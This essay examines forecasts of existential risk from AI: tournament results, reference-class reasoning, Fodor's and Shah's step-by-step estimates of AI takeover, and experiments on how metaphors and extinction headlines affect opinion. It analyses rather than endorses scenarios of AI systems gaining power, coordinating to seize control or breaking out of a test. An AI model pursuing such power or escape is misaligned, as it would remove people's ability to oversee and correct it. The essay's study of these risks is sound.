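If that is right, a ranking depends partly on how analysts classify risks that involve more than one threat. Suppose there is a 3% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, and AI would provide the decisive help in two cases out of three. An analyst who counts those cases under AI gets 2% for AI and 1% for pandemics, while one who counts them under pandemics gets 3% for pandemics and nothing for AI. The Lancet Commission counted AI-made weapons under AI and listed natural pandemics separately. But a takeover by a misaligned system would count under AI with either method, so treating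 AI only as an amplifier of other threats can leave out the case that worries many AI researchers most.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. Participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them.

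The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100. Its figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the discussion below it, and a later summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
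|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The institute reported that the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI and closest on nuclear war. For extinction, the ratio between the two groups' estimates is nearly the same for both risks. For a severe natural pandemic, the experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, a much smaller gap.

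The ranking of the threats also changes with the severity of the outcome. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but they thought extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Dividing their medians suggests that they expected roughly one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes.

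These estimates are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The experts' 3% is the median of only 29 people's estimates. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a million-fold. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who had thought more about probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

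The organisers also couldn't reward anyone for a correct forecast of extinction, so they paid participants partly for guessing what the others would say. Those who guessed best tended to give lower risks, and the five AI experts who guessed best put the risk of extinction at 0.24%. The best guessers might have been better forecasters generally, but the superforecasters' advantage came from guessing one another's views, and they are a small group who often talk to each other.

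Four months of argument changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this easier to explain if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where they couldn't be proved wrong for decades, than if they were weighing evidence methodically. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were.

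There are also more ordinary explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, complained that the discussion was spread over 59 questions when a few of them mattered most. He also noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met. The experts were not a random sample, either. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

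### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would by then have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes and the experts 24.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

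The evidence doesn't show that the experts were also right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts had been more optimistic about clean technology. Participants whose short-term forecasts were more accurate were neither more nor less worried about the long term.

Even if the superforecasters and the experts had both foreseen the AI of 2026 perfectly, they would probably still have disagreed about what such AI would do and whether people could stop it. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied had a median forecast of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. Told to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070, they raised it to 1%. The experts' forecast rose from 2% to 6%, so the assumption did not close the gap.

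The superforecasters, who were the more sceptical group in 2022, have since changed their minds about AI progress. In a survey that began in April 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the median expert by 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

The institute then asked experts and superforecasters about harm from AI in May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that both groups think a major harmful event driven by AI is more likely than not by 2050, but such an event could be far smaller than the catastrophe considered in the tournament.

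Other recent estimates use different thresholds for catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The areas include fraud and discrimination, and the threshold for "catastrophic" was far lower than a tenth of humanity dying, so this 10% and the tournament's 12% describe quite different events.

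Individual researchers give some of the highest figures. Anderson reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. That is over three times the tournament experts' figure for the whole century. Amodei's 25% refers to things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. People who work on a danger know more about it than outsiders, but they may have chosen the work because they were already worried.

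### Choosing a reference class

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed on risks with clear past data, such as natural pandemics and global warming, but disagreed about things that had never happened. To forecast those, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the group of past cases used to set a starting probability, and AI fits several.

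McCluskey recalled that sceptics thought of earlier technologies, such as the internet, that brought less change than enthusiasts predicted. Others think of prophets who announced the end of the world. The people most worried about AI often think of what happened to other species when humans arrived.

A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns each list into a number. If an event happened in s out of n past cases, and nothing else is known, the chance that it happens in the next case is

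(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The lists below are only illustrative. The first has 100 major technologies that did not destroy humanity. The second has 1,000 false predictions of doom. The third has four other kinds of human (Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small peoples of Flores and Luzon) that disappeared after our species evolved. Including them assumes that our ancestors were responsible, which is disputed.

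| Reference class | Disasters / cases | Starting probability | After evidence that favours disaster 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies | 0 / 100 | 1% | 4.7% |
| Predictions of doom | 0 / 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 4 / 4 | 83% | 96% |

The starting probabilities differ by a factor of more than 800, and the lists are easy to change. If only ten inventions count as comparable to AI, the first figure rises from 1% to 8%. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all survive, so adding them to the third list lowers the chance of extinction from 83% to 50%. But those apes also lost control of their future, so the chance of permanent disempowerment or worse rises to 90%. The first two lists, like Makrehchi's list of past upheavals, also can't include a case that nobody survived.

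The last column shows how new evidence changes the odds. Suppose AI agents break out of a test, and this is five times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in a safe one. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of disaster by five. Odds of 1 to 1,001 become 5 to 1,001, which is still 0.5%. Someone who started at those odds has updated correctly and remains unworried. They would need evidence favouring disaster by about 1,000 to 1 to reach even odds. Someone who started with new technologies would need about 100 to 1, while someone who started with species was already convinced before the break-out.

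In practice, people don't even agree on the factor of five. Someone who thinks of AI as another electricity may consider the break-out equally likely in both worlds, because all new technologies have accidents. The factor is then 1, so the estimate doesn't change. Someone who thinks of AI as a rival species sees the break-out as an early sign of what is coming.

Most sensible people will be unsure which class is right. Suppose somebody gives a weight of 45% to technologies, 45% to predictions of doom and 10% to species. The combined estimate is

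0.45 × 1% + 0.45 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 83% ≈ 9%.

Nearly all of the estimate comes from the last term. If the weight on species doubles to 20%, with the rest still divided equally, the estimate rises to 17%. If the weight falls to 1%, the estimate falls to about 1.4%. Evidence about what kind of thing AI is, such as whether models form lasting aims and make long plans to achieve them, can therefore matter more than a longer list of accidents. This may also be why the tournament's arguments about benchmarks achieved so little, since a very good tool and a rival species could both get a high score in mathematics.

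### Ord's figures and Fodor's criticism

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. He put the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in 30 and from nuclear war at one in 1,000. Because existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, his estimates should be somewhat higher than the tournament's.

James Fodor, a critic of the book, objected that Ord never showed how he got these numbers, which makes them impossible to check. He also noted that people have been predicting the end of the world for a very long time, with a poor record. His alternative was to split the AI risk into four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, and give each a probability:

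1. Somebody builds AI that outperforms people at essentially everything within a century (50%).
2. It gains the power to dominate humanity (10%).
3. It has a reason to do so (10%).
4. It causes extinction or keeps control permanently (10%).

Multiplied together, these give 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure. (Hadshar's comparison of estimates lists it as 0.0005%, apparently from adding a percentage sign to the decimal 0.0005.) Fodor wanted to show where he and Ord disagreed, and didn't want anyone to take the exact numbers seriously.

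On the second step, he pointed out that Hitler and Stalin were not the greatest minds of their time. They gained power by taking over existing institutions and inspiring loyalty or fear, which he thought would be hard for an AI without a body. On the fourth, he argued that an AI in charge could change its aims, as people do, so its rule would not necessarily be bad forever.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that it was good to write down explicit steps but disagreed with most of what Fodor put in them. He replied that even if power comes more from charm or organisation than from intelligence, AI might surpass people at those things. He saw no reason why an AI without a body couldn't build relationships through a screen. He also thought there was a less than 1% chance that an AI misaligned enough to subjugate humanity would later change its mind and stop.

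Shah's own figures for the four steps were 80%, 5%, 30% and 99%, which multiply to about 1.2%. But he doubted that a single system would take over, and found it more plausible that many AI systems would have a motive to seize power and coordinate. He gave that a 10% chance once such AI exists, which makes the total 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.99, or about 8%. His beliefs therefore gave either 1% or 8%, depending on how he divided up the story. Splitting a risk into steps makes the reasoning visible, as Fodor wanted, but it can produce a low number by leaving out other routes to the same disaster.

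Shah's argument about the last step is stronger than Fodor's, because an AI in control might have none of the weaknesses that have ended human dictatorships. Changing only that step from 10% to 99% raises Fodor's total tenfold, to 0.5%. Fodor's doubts about the second and third steps are harder to dismiss, and they account for most of the remaining gap between his estimate and Ord's.

Fodor's criticism also changes the size of the AI risk estimate more than AI's place in the ranking. He applied the same method to engineered pandemics and estimated their risk at two in a million, thousands of times lower than Ord's one in 30. AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics by Ord's figures, and 250 times as dangerous by Fodor's.

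## What comparisons do to public and political judgement

A forecaster who openly chooses a reference class can see how much that choice changes the estimate. Most people hear or read comparisons in speeches and headlines, and it is harder to tell whether a comparison changed their minds or just fit a view they already held.

Writers on AI often assume that comparisons influence public and political judgement. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, repeats the common example that calling AI development a "race" emphasises speed over safety and could lead to hasty policies. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the word's associations rather than from measured changes in opinion. Stone also warns that claims about the political effects of metaphors can mislead when scholars cite experiments from other fields without defining their terms.

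### Analogies in the decision to fight in Vietnam

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong asked whether historical analogies shaped American policy or only helped leaders justify it. He interviewed senior officials and read newly declassified documents on the decisions of 1965, when President Johnson sent large numbers of ground troops to Vietnam.

Three analogies mattered most. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, which suggested that concessions invite further aggression. The Korean War suggested that American troops could stop a communist invasion, but that China might intervene if they went too far. Opponents of sending troops pointed to Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954.

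Khong concluded that officials used these analogies to think as well as to persuade. The Korean analogy helps to explain why Johnson sent troops but rejected the heaviest bombing, which might have brought China into the war. If officials had used the analogy only to persuade, it could have justified either level of force. This is good evidence, but it concerns one set of decisions, and we can't test what officials would have decided in 1965 without the memory of Korea.

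In other cases, people seem to choose the analogy that fits their politics. When Schuman and Corning asked Americans about the Iraq war, 84% of Democrats but only 41% of Republicans likened it to Vietnam.

In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) had 4,444 Americans read about a president's foreign policy decisions and chose at random who would see the president use a historical analogy to justify them. Agreement that the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher with an analogy than without one. Other reasoned arguments, such as experts' advice, worked about as well, so much of the benefit may come from giving any sensible reason. Blair and colleagues also cite a 1973 study by the historian Ernest May, who found that policymakers tend to use the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it fits.

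### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one that described it as a virus infecting the city, with the same statistics. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the "beast" group mainly proposed more policing or punishment, compared with 56% of the "virus" group. The others mostly proposed social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the part of the text that had influenced them most.

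In a second experiment, changing a single word from "beast" to "virus" had nearly the same effect. The effect disappeared when participants saw the word on its own before reading a text without the metaphor. In another pair of experiments, the metaphor influenced which information people wanted to look up when it came at the start of the text, but not when it came at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky inferred that an early metaphor affects how people interpret everything they read after it.

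*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) found no such effect in four experiments, one Dutch and three American. The researchers added a neutral version in which crime was simply a "problem". In the two experiments that measured opinions before and after reading, people moved towards tougher enforcement whichever version they read. The first three experiments were too small to detect a slight effect, but the fourth had 1,026 participants and found no effect either.

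Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that people had come to see one of the answer options, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. In 2011 people rated these programmes as slightly closer to enforcement than to reform, but by 2014 they rated them as closer to reform. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified that option, they found an effect of about five points in both Steen's fourth experiment and a new one of their own.

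A finding that depends on reclassifying answers after seeing the results is weak evidence, especially since the "virus" readers had looked tougher on crime when the combined data were classified the old way. A further experiment is more convincing because it left out the disputed answer and offered only two choices, street patrols or better education.

| Experiment | Chose enforcement after "beast" | After "virus" | Gap in percentage points |
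|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| 2011, one word changed | 71% | 54% | 17 |
| 2015, two choices only | 61% | 53% | 8 |

In the two-choice experiment, the gap between Republicans and Democrats was 22 points, nearly three times the effect of the metaphor. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported that metaphors could have a larger effect than party affiliation.

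A German experiment with 115 people also had mixed results. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, found the expected difference when they left out answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally. The difference was not statistically significant when they included those answers, as the original study had done.

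Metaphors can probably shift opinion on an unfamiliar problem by a few points, but not reliably. Comparing AI to nuclear war might have a stronger effect than the metaphors tested in experiments. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors scholars identify in political texts are typically more negative and extreme than the ones experimenters test.

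### What people liken AI to

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?", surveying about 1,000 different people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like … because …" in their own words, then said whether they trusted AI and would use it.

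Cheng and colleagues discarded unusable answers and sorted most of the remaining 11,790 into 20 groups. In the largest groups, people likened AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) or a search engine (9%). About 1% likened it to a god and 0.5% to a thief. None of the 20 groups was about nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, but the question was about how AI works, not how dangerous it is, so this doesn't show that people reject those comparisons.

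The researchers used language models to score the answers. To score human-likeness, for example, a model estimated whether "he" or "it" was the more natural word for AI in each metaphor. Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and the average warmth of the metaphors rose by 41%, while their average competence fell by 8%. More people described AI as a friend, teacher or assistant, and fewer as a computer or search engine.

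People who chose metaphors that portray AI as warm or competent tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it, while those who called it a thief trusted it less. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to use AI. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised these figures to 21% and 18%, respectively.

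Cheng and colleagues say that their data can't establish causation. Someone may trust a chatbot because they think of it as a friend, or they may call it a friend because it has been useful and they already trust it.

### Headlines about extinction

A common objection to comparing AI with nuclear war is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday for this reason, and *Big bang, low bar* responds to that editorial.

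Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

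The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, where people in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

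This is fairly strong evidence that warnings about extinction don't distract the public from other harms, at least just after people read a few headlines. It is much weaker evidence about politicians. Ministers have limited time and research agencies have limited budgets, so attention to extinction could displace other work even if voters remain worried about both.

The experiments also can't isolate the effect of any one comparison, because the groups read about different subjects. A more direct test would give everyone the same description of AI and change only whether it compared the danger to nuclear weapons, a pandemic, climate change or an arms race. Researchers would need to ask which policies people wanted as well as how worried they were, because readers of the nuclear version might prefer treaties and secrecy while equally worried readers of the pandemic version might prefer monitoring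 and early restrictions.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) doubt that extinction is an effective message. They argue that campaigns built around it have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They say people become more concerned when messages describe closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. This is useful advice for a campaign, but it isn't evidence about how likely extinction is.

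### Asking the public to rank the threats

Polls can give very different impressions of how worried people are about AI, depending on the question. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction. About 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. In June it showed people the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, and about 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

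These results are compatible. Someone who gives nuclear war a 2% chance of causing extinction and AI a 1.9% chance will choose nuclear war in the first poll and may still agree with the sentence in the second. The first poll therefore doesn't show how many people rank AI a close second. The second may exaggerate support, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters show them, and agreeing that something should be a priority commits them to nothing.

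Asking for numbers doesn't solve the problem, because the answers can depend heavily on whether pollsters ask for odds or percentages. The two Rethink Priorities polls are also more than three years old, so they can't show how people reacted to the break-ins of 2026.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence to the European Parliament in September 2023, and the British government held its summit at Bletchley Park that November. It is hard to know how much the comparison contributed to governments' interest in AI safety, because ChatGPT had appeared the previous year and they would probably have turned to the subject anyway.

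### Whose interests the comparisons serve

Some critics suspect company leaders of warning about extinction because it is good for business. An essay in The Wire Science asks why the people who build and profit from AI are leading these warnings. One of its answers is that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat takes far less sacrifice than dealing with the harm AI already causes. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly argues that the existential-risk framing used by wealthy parties in the global North draws investment into the digital economy at the expense of poorer countries. Other critics say the warnings advertise the products' power, or that companies want rules too expensive for smaller rivals.

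The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the accusation about rivals in 2023, in an essay that likened fear of AI to earlier panics about new technology. But he has an interest too, because his firm invests in AI companies and in 2025 helped finance a political fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict state regulation of AI. Investors who want light rules can benefit from comparing AI with ordinary technologies, just as a company that wants to look important can benefit from comparing it with nuclear weapons.

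Commercial interest can't explain all the warnings. Yoshua Bengio and Alan Robock had no AI company to promote when they signed the 2023 statement, and Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google. Commercial interest can't explain every milder comparison either. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, are academics, and they want more auditing and monitoring.

Evidence is mixed on whether companies want regulation to keep out competitors. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it mostly spares small firms. In 2024 OpenAI opposed an earlier, stricter California bill, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the statement on extinction the year before. This opposition fits poorly with a plan to keep rivals out through regulation, and better with the complaint in The Wire Science that a company gives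 up little by issuing a general warning.

Behaviour that costs a company money is better evidence of its sincerity. Anthropic's pause in releasing new advanced models will presumably lose it some revenue. OpenAI's pauses in training are harder to interpret because they followed security failures that could have harmed its business. The nuclear comparison also doesn't always help Anthropic, since Ben Thompson turned it against the company.

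Whether a comparison is sound doesn't depend on whether the person or company making it stands to gain. Motives matter more when outsiders can't check the facts behind the comparison. Anyone can examine how far AI resembles enriched uranium, but when Anthropic tells investors that its research has accelerated dramatically and redacts much of the evidence, readers have to decide how far to trust the company.
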